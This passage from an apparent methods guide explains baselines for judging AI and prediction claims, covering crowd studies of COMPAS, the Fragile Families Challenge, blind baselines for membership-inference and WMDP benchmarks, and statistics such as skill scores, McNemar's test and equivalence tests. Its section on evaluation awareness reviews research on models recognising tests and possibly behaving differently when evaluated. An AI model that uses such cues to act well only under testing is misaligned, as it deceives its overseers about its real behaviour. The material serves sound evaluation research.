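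The crowd's AUC of 0.709 was within the formula's range, so the crowd ranked defendants about as well as the formula did. But the crowd was overconfident, with participants often agreeing almost unanimously about defendants whose future was far from certain, as people tend to when they all react to the same two facts. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the votes as probabilities, and for a plain yes-or-no decision the crowd still does about as well as the formula. However, courts often choose among more than two options, such as prison, supervised release and no restriction, and to do that they need to know how large the risk is.

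### Would richer data do better?

The evidence so far covers one outcome and uses fairly thin records. Complex models might predict better than any short formula if they had years of detailed data and better methods. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this with the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was 15.

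The data came from a survey of families whose children were born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. Interviewers questioned the families at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Competitors received about 12,000 variables from birth to age nine for all 4,242 families, and the age-15 outcomes for half of them. The organisers withheld the outcomes for the other half, using some for a public leaderboard and the rest for the final test. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), and whether the household had experienced material hardship, an eviction, a layoff or job training.

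*Patterns, predictions, and actions (2021)*, a machine learning textbook, describes hundreds of researchers submitting thousands of models over five months. *The Benchmarking Epistemology (2025)* puts the number of models submitted in the end at 160. The score was R², which has the constant guess built into it. It compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average of the training data for everyone:

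R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. The best layoff model therefore had 3% less squared error than predicting the average.

The organisers also had a strong but simple baseline, a linear regression on four variables that an expert in the field had designed. The winning models beat it only modestly. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge (2018)* expanded the data to more than 20,000 features, almost ten for each of the 2,121 families with known outcomes. With so many features and so few families, a program will find many patterns that occur in the sample only by chance. The team came first on three outcomes but eighth on material hardship and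 eleventh on eviction, so its methods had no general advantage.

The organisers chose only six outcomes and might have happened to pick unpredictable ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), including Salganik, automated the procedure and applied it to 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The selected models had a median R² of 0.03 and did no better than guessing the average for 31% of the outcomes.

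Designing an expert baseline for each of the 484 outcomes was impractical, so the researchers used a simpler one. For each outcome, a program picked the feature most closely associated with it and fitted a regression on that feature alone. The complex models' median gain in R² over this baseline was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

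In one apparent exception, complex models predicted teenagers' height much better than a one-feature rule, but adding a second feature to the rule closed nearly all of the gap. For measured height, the selected complex model had an R² of 0.62, while a rule using only the child's sex had 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine by hand, the simple model also reached 0.62. For height as the teenagers reported it, the same addition raised the simple model from 0.31 to 0.58, against 0.61 for the complex one. Nearly all of the complex models' advantage therefore came down to the fact that tall nine-year-olds become tall teenagers. When a model beats a one-feature rule by a lot, someone who knows the subject should add the next most obvious feature to the rule and compare again before concluding that the model has found something subtle.

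Some outcomes were fairly predictable, which matters for privacy. The R² was 0.53 for household income and 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent. Outcomes about parents were generally easier to predict than outcomes about teenagers. This may be partly because many questions about parents had appeared in earlier rounds of the survey, but the difference remained for outcomes that no earlier round had measured.

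Cantrell and colleagues' results so far come from half of the families, about 2,100, and they are holding back the other half for a final check. Their automatic procedure roughly matched the Challenge winners on the outcomes both studies covered, but a researcher who worked on one outcome for months might do better. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests that lives may simply be hard to predict over a six-year gap, but a sample of this size can't rule out that far more data would help.

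Researchers have since tried larger datasets and language models. *life2vec* trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on registry data covering six million Danes, and found that the sequence of events in a person's life helps to predict death and other outcomes. Few countries have such registries, so *LifeSentence (2026)* starts from a language model already trained on ordinary text. It describes each event in a person's survey record as a sentence, then trains the model further to predict what comes next or to fill in the events between an early history and a later state.

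Showing that event sequences carry a signal shows only that a model can beat chance. A natural baseline for predicting death is a table of mortality by age and sex. For income, employment or marriage, it is the assumption that next year will be like this year, which weather forecasters call persistence and use as a standard reference. These comparisons matter more for language models, because they are trained on a great deal of text about how lives usually go. Such a model could write a plausible life story for a 40-year-old Danish teacher without having inferred anything about the particular teacher in the data. It might also predict better than the simple methods, which can be tested by scoring all of them on the same people.

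### Running a human baseline

Researchers first have to decide whom the participants represent. The right baseline is ordinary readers if the claim is that a model can do something they can't, but probation officers if the model is meant to replace them. Dressel and Farid assumed that their participants had little or no expertise in criminal justice, but did not ask them. Holsinger and colleagues note that the task was listed on the website as "Predicting Crime", with "criminal justice" among its keywords, and might have attracted people with some training. A neutral title and a question about background at the end of the session would address this.

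By default, participants see whatever the model sees, as for any strong baseline. In the COMPAS experiments, the researchers had already picked out the facts that matter. Holsinger and colleagues argue that this gave participants an edge, because officials in a real case must find those facts among a lot of irrelevant material. A participant's score then partly reflects the researchers' knowledge of what predicts crime. The short description is therefore a good test of whether a few facts are enough, but it doesn't represent a judge's work well. Researchers interested in both can randomly assign participants to the short description or the full file, as Lin and colleagues did with their two versions.

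People and the models they are compared with should also have had similar practice. An AI model may get worked examples in its prompt, and a formula learns from thousands of known outcomes, but a participant without feedback has no known outcomes to learn from. If participants get feedback during the test, however, their average over all 50 answers includes early ones they gave before they had learned the task. Holsinger and colleagues propose training participants with feedback and then testing them without it on new cases. This measures how well people do after practice, and testing a second group without training measures how well beginners do.

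How researchers pay participants affects their effort and honesty. The original participants earned $1, plus $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time. A bonus with a threshold gives participants little reason to try harder if they are far below it or comfortably above it. It also rewards only the yes-or-no answer, so it can't be used to elicit probabilities. Lin and colleagues paid the same $1, plus up to $5 based on 1 minus the squared error, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Under this score, a participant who thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of rearrest can expect the highest score by reporting 20%.

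- Reporting 20% earns an expected score of 1 − (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.84.
- Reporting 0% earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.
- Reporting 50% earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The participant does best by reporting what they believe. Average pay was about $25 an hour, enough to motivate participants to read carefully and perhaps to look things up. Holsinger and colleagues point out that a quick internet search shows that age, sex and criminal history are good predictors of crime. Researchers should say whether searching is allowed and give the model the same access.

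Some participants click through without reading. Lin and colleagues included two attention checks and analysed only the 71% of participants who passed both. Excluding the rest is sensible, but it raises the human score, so researchers should set the exclusion rule before seeing the results and report the score with and without those exclusions.

The number of cases limits precision as much as the number of people judging them does. With 1,000 defendants and an accuracy of around 65%, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, however many people judge each defendant. Comparing the two methods' answers case by case can narrow this margin somewhat.

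With only 50 answers per person, individual scores are mostly noise. Bansak reports that the original participants ranged from 38% to 80% accuracy, but among 400 people who each had a 62% chance of being right on every case, about two would reach 80% by luck. The top scores therefore don't show that the best participants were much better than COMPAS. Researchers would have to test top scorers again on new cases to find out whether they have real skill. The same caution applies to a claim that a model "beats the best human" in a small panel.

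Reporting a pooled answer instead of individual results turned a narrow loss into a tie. The average individual is the right baseline for a lone stalker or a single judge. A majority vote better estimates what the evidence reveals to human readers in general, because it cancels out individual mistakes. If the model's own answer is a majority of 20 attempts, comparing it with single participants gives the model an unfair advantage. AUCs need the same care, because Lin and colleagues computed the AUC for each person and then averaged the results, while Dressel and Farid's figure came from pooled votes, which often do better than the average individual.

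Readers can judge these choices only if the researchers disclose them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, a developer with a human baseline reports how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and any differences between their test and the AI's. If it summarises their scores with a statistic other than the mean or the one it used for the model, it must briefly justify that choice. A developer without a human baseline explains why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offers another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

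These choices make the income claim from the previous section expensive to test. Each of the 1,000 Reddit users has 50 comments, or about 2,000 words if a comment averages 40. A participant would need about an hour and a half to read the comments of ten users. Five independent readings of every user would therefore require 500 participants and cost close to $19,000 at $25 an hour. Using only 200 of the users would cut that cost by 80%, but the margin of error on the human score would then be about seven points, which is larger than the claimed lead of five points.

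## Blind baselines: hiding the evidence the model is said to use

A blind baseline is usually much cheaper than a human one and often needs only a few minutes of computing. If pupils can answer a reading test without seeing the passage, their marks are no evidence that they read it. Likewise, if a method that cannot see the relevant evidence scores as well as an AI model, the model's score does not show that it used that evidence.

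A strong blind baseline is a reason to distrust the test, but the model may still have used the evidence that was hidden from the baseline. A pupil who read the passage and a pupil who guessed well can get the same mark, and only a better test would tell them apart.

### How to build one

Researchers first decide which evidence the claim depends on. For a claim that an attack extracts information from a trained model, it is the model's responses. For a claim that a model knows the answers to exam questions, it is the questions. The researchers then take four steps:

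1. Delete that evidence from every case and keep everything else.
2. Divide the cases into a training part and a held-out part, with all cases from the same author or user in the same part.
3. Train a simple classifier, such as one that counts words, to predict the right answer from what is left.
4. Score it on the held-out cases with the same measure as the model.

For multiple-choice questions, a language model can replace the classifier. Researchers show it the options without the question and ask it to choose.

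### Membership inference without a model

A fair test of membership inference needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Researchers who train their own model can arrange this by picking the training set at random. They can't do this for a large language model that a company has already trained on much of the web. Many have instead taken members from sources that were probably in the training data, and non-members from similar sources that probably weren't, often because the non-members appeared later.

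Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that a program can easily tell such groups apart without querying any model. On eight published datasets, their blind methods scored higher than the best previously reported attack. In the table, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Main difference between the groups | Measure | Best attack | Blind method |
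|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Date | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Date | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Date | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Date | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Date | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Date | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Method of collection | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
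| Gutenberg | Method of collection | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the margins are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the datasets that were not public, which makes those comparisons less exact. But even a tie between a blind method and an attack shows that the dataset can't be used to establish what the attack learned from the model.

Their simplest method is *date detection*. WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated 2023 or later. The program extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if the latest one falls before 2023. This works because few texts mention specific future dates, though it fails on a new article that mentions only old dates. It caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best attack did. For scientific papers, the program instead reads the years in the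 citations and predicts "member" if none is 2022 or later. This caught 10.6% of members with no false positives.

*Word counts* use more of the text. The researchers train a classifier on 80% of the texts to learn which words go with membership, then score it on the other 20%. They repeat this with different splits and combine the results. On WikiMIA, using word counts raised the share of members identified to 94.7%.

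Testing on held-out texts stops the classifier from succeeding by memorising the members, but those texts may not be different enough from the training texts. BookMIA consists of passages from books, so a classifier can learn a character's name from one passage and recognise it in another. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's passages in either the training set or the held-out set, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, which is still far above guessing but below the best attack's 0.880. On this dataset, the blind method relied on words specific to particular authors to beat the best attack.

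*Rare-word selection* is meant to produce a few very confident predictions. For every phrase of one to five words, the program calculates the share of members and the share of non-members that contain it. It picks the phrase with the highest ratio of member share to non-member share, then repeats the search. A new text counts as a member if it contains any of the chosen phrases.

Rare words gave some signal even when the groups were only a month apart. In a dataset of papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month and a large computer vision conference had its deadline. Words that pointed to February, such as "pre-registered" and "speaker-dependent", were weaker signals. They caught 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, where random flagging would catch 1%.

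The word-based methods needed labelled texts, which a real attacker seldom has, so they don't show that anyone could identify a company's training data by counting words. They also don't show that the published attacks work by detecting dates, only that this can't be ruled out with these datasets. An author who runs such an attack on a novel from the 1990s and gets the result "member" may have learned only that the novel is old.

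Separate evidence indicates that dates do help some of the attacks. Das and colleagues report that Duan and others (2024) attacked Pythia, a family of open models, and found that the attacks did better as the time gap between members and non-members grew. Duan's team and another led by Maini also showed that some attacks fail once the gap is gone.

A random split, as in Carlini and colleagues' coin-flip game, prevents the problem, because a blind method can then beat guessing only by luck. For language models, Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models trained on collections such as the Pile, which have a clear division between training and test data. Duan's and Maini's teams found that particular attacks failed, but a stronger one might succeed on a random split, so their results do not prove that language models reveal nothing about their training data.

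### Hazardous-knowledge questions without the question

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge related to weapons. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts wrote them to cover facts that are harmless but close to dangerous ones. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model could help build a weapon, but a high score should at least show that the model knows the facts.

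Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, scored 44.0% when shown the whole question, about the same as always choosing the longest option.

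Farrell and colleagues wanted to study only knowledge stored in the model, so they put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 questions that Gemma-2b-it answered correctly every time. This excludes lucky guesses and a preference for the letter A, but not a preference for long answers, because reordering the options doesn't change their length. When they deleted the question itself, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in every order. They also noticed that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct, and that the model tended to choose them regardless of the other options.

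O'Brien and colleagues used blind language models to remove WMDP questions that can be answered from the options alone. They showed only the options to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, which chose correctly 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time, respectively. The researchers included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

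All three models were right on 405 questions, or 31.81%. If each had guessed at random, they would all have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

They needed it to judge a safety measure. They had filtered out documents related to biological threats before training models from scratch, and wanted to know how much the models still learned about those threats. The strong filter removed more documents than the weak one.

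| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The 868 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full benchmark, the strongly filtered model scores 15 points above random guessing, which suggests that it kept a fair amount of hazardous knowledge. On the robust subset, it scores about 10 points above random guessing.

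Even those 10 points may not reflect knowledge. Llama 3.3 was right on about 696 questions without seeing them, and the robust subset leaves out 405 of these. It was therefore right on about 291 of the 868 questions that remain, or 34%, which is nearly the same as the filtered models scored with the questions visible. The same arithmetic gives 29% and 27% for the other two blind models. Llama 3.3 is a much larger model and may be better at guessing, so this doesn't prove that the filtered models were guessing too, but it does show that 25% is too low a baseline for the robust subset.

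In a second version of the test, the researchers give the model a question without listing the options together. They calculate the probability it assigns to each answer separately, adjust for length and take the most probable. This works for only 1,076 of the questions, because an answer such as "Both A and C" makes no sense alone. The filtered models performed at about chance level.

Guessable questions can also distort research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Researchers often test whether further training brings the knowledge back. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suspected that some of the apparent recovery on WMDP's cybersecurity questions is skill at guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where further training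 raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the 7 others. These samples are so small that the result does little more than justify further study.

### Shallow cues and reconstructed questions

A model can pick the right option without seeing the question in two different ways. Suppose the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and answer accordingly. Only the second method needs relevant knowledge, and it needs much of what the question was meant to test.

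*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that separates the two. Three strong language models see only the options, choose an answer and write down what they think the question was. Another model then judges whether the reconstructed question means the same as the real one. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the reconstruction is wrong.

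The distinction greatly changes the results. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly without seeing them. After the tool set aside the questions that the models had reconstructed, the share with shortcuts was 6%. But the judge agreed with human annotators on only 82% of a sample of 271 questions, and always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%.

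An earlier study, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), examined the reasoning that models wrote while answering school science questions with only the answer options visible. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

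A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A model that remembers a question from its training data could also appear to have worked out the answer. The researchers found no reconstruction that copied the original word for word, but they could not rule out memorisation.

Many of WMDP-Bio's 405 guessable questions seem to require knowledge of biology. The strong filter, which deleted biology documents from the training data, cut accuracy on these questions from 73.3% to 49.1%, removing about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. If only the length of the options gave the answers away, the filter should have made little difference. Researchers who drop all 405 questions therefore lose some good ones along with the bad. BenchMarker's audit of 12 benchmarks did not include WMDP, so it provides no estimate of how many of the 405 are bad.

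Whether a clever reconstruction counts as a flaw depends on the claim. Reconstructing a virology question from its four options is good evidence that a model knows virology. But if the claim is that a model understands what it sees in a video, answering without the video is a problem, however clever the method. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored well above chance on all six video benchmarks tested with no video.

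They also tried a repair in which AI agents searched each video with the options hidden and saw them only when it was time to choose. Across three agents and six benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 3.4 percentage points of the agents' accuracy with the options visible from the start. The agents therefore did not need the options to guide their search. But they could still exploit the options in the final choice, so the repaired test also needs a blind baseline.

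### Telling a test from real use

Safety tests are less informative if a model can recognise them, because it might behave well only during tests. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and others, 2025) measured it by showing models transcripts of conversations and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes that dataset as 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

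Later papers give different figures for how well people did. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human AUC as about 0.92, which would put people well ahead of the best model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) gives it as 0.819, which would make the two about equal. The lower figure may refer only to the chat transcripts, since that paper used no other part of the dataset.

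Newer models do well on newer material. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts and tested 12 models, whose AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. But the transcripts also differ in which model wrote them, and this affects the ratings. When six models each judged real-use transcripts written by all six, every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and the identity of the writing model accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. If most of the real-use transcripts come from one model, a judge can do well by recognising that model's style. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real-use transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

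Format is a more obvious giveaway. Tests often consist of multiple-choice questions, which people seldom type into a chatbot. Nobody can delete the purpose of a conversation and keep the rest, so Devbunova varied purpose and format separately. The study used four sets of prompts:

- benchmark questions;
- opening lines from a dialogue test, which look like ordinary conversation;
- real requests to a chatbot;
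- real requests that another AI model had rewritten as benchmark questions.

Devbunova then trained two *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained only on benchmark questions and real requests, as in earlier research, and the other on all four sets. The table gives the share of prompts each probe labelled as tests.

| Prompts | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on all four |
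|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect format. Rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure hardly affected it, and Devbunova had already matched the real requests and benchmark questions in its training data for length.

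Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the purpose of a prompt, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Each set came from its own source or process, and the probe was tested on new prompts from the same four sets, so it could have learned to recognise lines from that particular dialogue test and the style of the AI model that rewrote the requests. A word-count classifier trained on the same prompts would be a useful blind baseline. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that Llama 3.1 represents the purpose of a prompt. Testing the probe on a fifth set of prompts from a new source would be better still.

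Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models directly. On Needham's chat transcripts, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, where format no longer reveals the answer, the best AUC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both close to chance. For these models, format explains most of the apparent ability. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of leading commercial models, which scored higher to begin with.

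Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on the models' internal activity for questions from another dataset, then tested it on reworded versions of questions it had not seen. Its AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though the rewording cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probe therefore did not depend on exact wording, but a reworded question keeps its subject, so the probe may have relied on the subjects that tests tend to cover.

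A model that recognises tests only by their format can still mislead the people testing it, because any reliable cue would let it behave differently in tests. Nayan and colleagues examined whether models do so by adding a sentence to harmful requests. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the results do not fit a simple pattern of good behaviour in tests and bad behaviour elsewhere.

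### When a blind baseline finds nothing

A blind baseline that does no better than guessing is reassuring, but the method may have been too weak to find the cue. LAION-MI, a dataset of captioned images, was designed to make members and non-members alike. Its creators translated the non-members' foreign captions into English, trained a classifier to tell the groups apart, and selected captions on which it did badly. A plot showed that the two groups overlapped. Das and colleagues suspected that unusual captions would still be easy to tell apart, and found that a few rare words, and even single Russian letters, identified members. Researchers should therefore try more than one blind method and look at the most confident predictions as well as the average.

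Hiding the evidence also hides some cues. If the correct option repeats a distinctive word from the question, a model can match the two without understanding either. A blind baseline will miss this cue because the question is hidden. Researchers can test for it by keeping the question visible and scoring a rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the question.

A blind baseline can also miss memorisation. A word-count classifier starts with no knowledge, so its score can't show whether a language model saw the questions and answers during training. BenchMarker's search found 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA questions online. The answer key may also be wrong. Piercy and colleagues had people check LVBench, one of the six video benchmarks, and corrected 20.5% of its answers.

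Researchers can at least test whether their blind method would detect a cue of a given strength by planting one. For example, they can add a harmless word to a tenth of the members and none of the non-members, then run the method again. If it misses the planted word, its failure on the original data is only weak evidence that the data contain no such cue.

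## Measuring the margin over the baseline

The *margin over the baseline* is how much better a model does than the best simple method, with the uncertainty in that figure. Researchers often state it in percentage points, but the same gap can mean different things. A model with 70% accuracy leads a 60% baseline by ten points, and one with 99% accuracy leads an 89% baseline by ten points, but the second has eliminated nearly all of the baseline's errors. A *skill score* allows for this by dividing the lead by the largest lead possible:

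margin = (model − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A perfect model scores 1, a tie is 0, and a model that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

### Why the choice of baseline changes the margin

Suppose that a tool predicts whether 1,000 defendants will reoffend and is right about 700 of them. Always answering "no" would be right about 600, and a formula using age and prior convictions is right about 670. (These figures are fictitious.)

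- Over the constant guess, the margin is (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.25.
- Over the two-feature formula, it is (0.70 − 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67) = 0.09.

The tool makes 300 errors, which is 25% fewer than the constant guess and 9% fewer than the formula. Its developer could truthfully advertise either percentage, but only the 9% is relevant to whether the tool infers anything beyond age and criminal record. In Lin and colleagues' results on any rearrest, COMPAS has a margin of 0.27 over always answering "no" and −0.09 over their logistic regression.

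The formula also works for AUC, where a perfect score is again 1, but it exaggerates small differences near the top of the scale. On the BookMIA dataset, the best membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.880, while the blind method from Das and colleagues had 0.914. The attack's margin is −0.40, although the two AUCs differ by only 0.034. Researchers should therefore report both scores next to the margin.

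The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is doubtful for reoffending. If no method could exceed 75% accuracy on these defendants, the tool's three-point lead over the baseline would be three of the eight points available. Nobody knows the real ceiling, so 1 is the safer value to use for it, but a small margin can mean that the outcome is hard to predict rather than that the model is poor.

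### Comparing two methods case by case

The tool's three-point lead might be luck. Because both methods judged the same defendants, researchers can sort the cases by which method was right.

| | Formula right | Formula wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Tool wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

In 850 cases, both methods were right or both were wrong, so these cases don't favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the other 150. If the methods were equally accurate, each of those cases would be as likely to favour the formula as the tool, and about 75 would go each way. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

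(90 − 60)² ÷ (90 + 60) = 6.0

If the two methods were equally accurate, a value this large would occur only about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the true margin, estimated at 0.09, could be from about 0.02 to 0.16.

Pairing the cases makes the comparison much more precise. A reader who knew only that the tool scored 70% and the formula 67% would have to treat the scores as coming from separate samples of 1,000 cases, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Researchers should therefore publish each method's answer to each case, or at least the four counts in the middle of the table.

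With 200 cases and the same three-point lead, 18 cases might favour the tool and 12 the formula. McNemar's statistic is then 6² ÷ 30 = 1.2, with a p-value of about 0.27. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points, so the formula might be slightly better or the tool much better, and the result doesn't establish which.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 predictions were ten for each of 100 people, a method that misjudged one person might make ten errors at once, and the interval would be too narrow. A *bootstrap* that resamples people solves this. Researchers draw 100 people at random from the test, allowing repeats, keep all ten predictions for each, and recalculate the lead. They do this thousands of times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure gives intervals for AUC, the true-positive rate at a fixed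 false-positive rate, and the margin itself.

When researchers test several baselines, the one that scores highest probably had some luck, so comparing the model only with that one tends to slightly understate the model's margin. They can avoid this by choosing the strongest baseline on other data, or they can require the model to beat every baseline at the usual 5% level. The second approach needs no correction for multiple tests, because each additional baseline only makes the claim harder to establish. Developers do need a correction if they claim success when the model beats any one of, say, eight baselines.

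### Showing that two methods are tied

People often report a result like the one with 200 cases as a tie, but "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal". If it did, a critic could show that any model was no better than a simple formula by testing it on very few cases.

An *equivalence test* requires evidence for the tie. Before the test, the researchers choose the smallest lead that would matter, say three points. They declare a tie only if the data rule out a lead of three points or more in either direction. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. (An interval of 90% corresponds to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

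Suppose that a model and a baseline disagree on 150 of 1,000 cases, and that the model is right on 76 of these and the baseline on 74. The model leads by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to 2.2, so the methods are tied. Now suppose that they disagree on 30 of 200 cases and each is right on 15. Their scores are identical, but the interval runs from −4.5 to 4.5, so the test does not show a tie. If two methods really are equally accurate and disagree on 15% of cases, researchers need about 1,400 cases for an 80% chance of showing a tie.

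A model can also be statistically significantly better than a baseline and still equivalent to it in practice. With 100,000 cases and the same rate of disagreement, chance is very unlikely to explain a half-point lead, but the lead is still far too small to matter under the three-point rule.

In the fictitious income example, the model got 61% of 1,000 users right and word counts got 57%, while the claim required a lead of five points. If only the model was right about 95 users and only word counts were right about 55, the 95% interval for the lead would run from 1.6 to 6.4 points. The model therefore beats word counts, but its lead on this test is only four points. Its lead among all such users could still be more than five, and only a larger test could rule that out.

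Before they see the interval, researchers have to set the smallest lead that matters, because afterward they could choose a threshold just outside it. The right threshold depends on the use. A lead of three percentage points is 30 people in every thousand, which may be trivial for advertising but is a lot if those people stay in prison.

### Skill scores for probabilities

Many models state a probability instead of answering yes or no. For these, researchers can measure the average squared error with the Brier score, as Bansak did. The skill version of that score compares the model with a reference forecast:

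Brier skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

The usual reference forecast gives every case the same probability, the base rate *p*, and has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The result has the same form as the R² used in the Fragile Families Challenge.

In Broward County, 48% of defendants were rearrested, so the constant forecast scores 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.250. Bansak's crowd of untrained people scored 0.240, a skill of 0.04. The logistic regression's scores ranged from 0.203 to 0.222, which give skills between 0.11 and 0.19.

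The choice of reference forecast matters most for rare outcomes. Police rearrested 11% of the defendants for a violent crime, so predicting 11% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.098. A model that scores 0.090 would look excellent compared with predicting 50% for everyone, which scores 0.250, but its skill over the base rate would be just 0.08.

Researchers should take the base rate from the training data, because a reference forecast based on the test cases' own rate uses information from the answers. They should also calculate skill against the strongest simple method, for example by putting the two-feature formula's Brier score in the denominator. To compare two methods, researchers subtract one's squared error from the other's for each case, average the differences and use the bootstrap to get an interval. McNemar's test doesn't apply because one forecast can be slightly or much better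 than another.

### Adding information to the baseline's prediction

A model with no margin over the baseline may still use information that the baseline doesn't. Researchers can test this by taking cases that receive the same baseline prediction and checking whether the model separates them.

Suppose the two-feature formula gives each of 400 defendants a 30% chance of reoffending. The tool rates 200 of them "higher" and 200 "lower". If it adds no information, about 30% of each group will reoffend. But suppose 80 of the first group (40%) and 40 of the second (20%) reoffend. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a large difference between groups of this size, so the tool has added information.

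Predicting 30% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.210. Predicting 40% for one group and 20% for the other gives an average score of 0.200, which is a modest improvement, equal to a skill score of 0.05 relative to predicting 30% for everyone.

Predictions usually vary too much to sort into groups like this, so researchers use a logistic regression with two inputs:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × (baseline's log-odds) + *c* × (model's log-odds)

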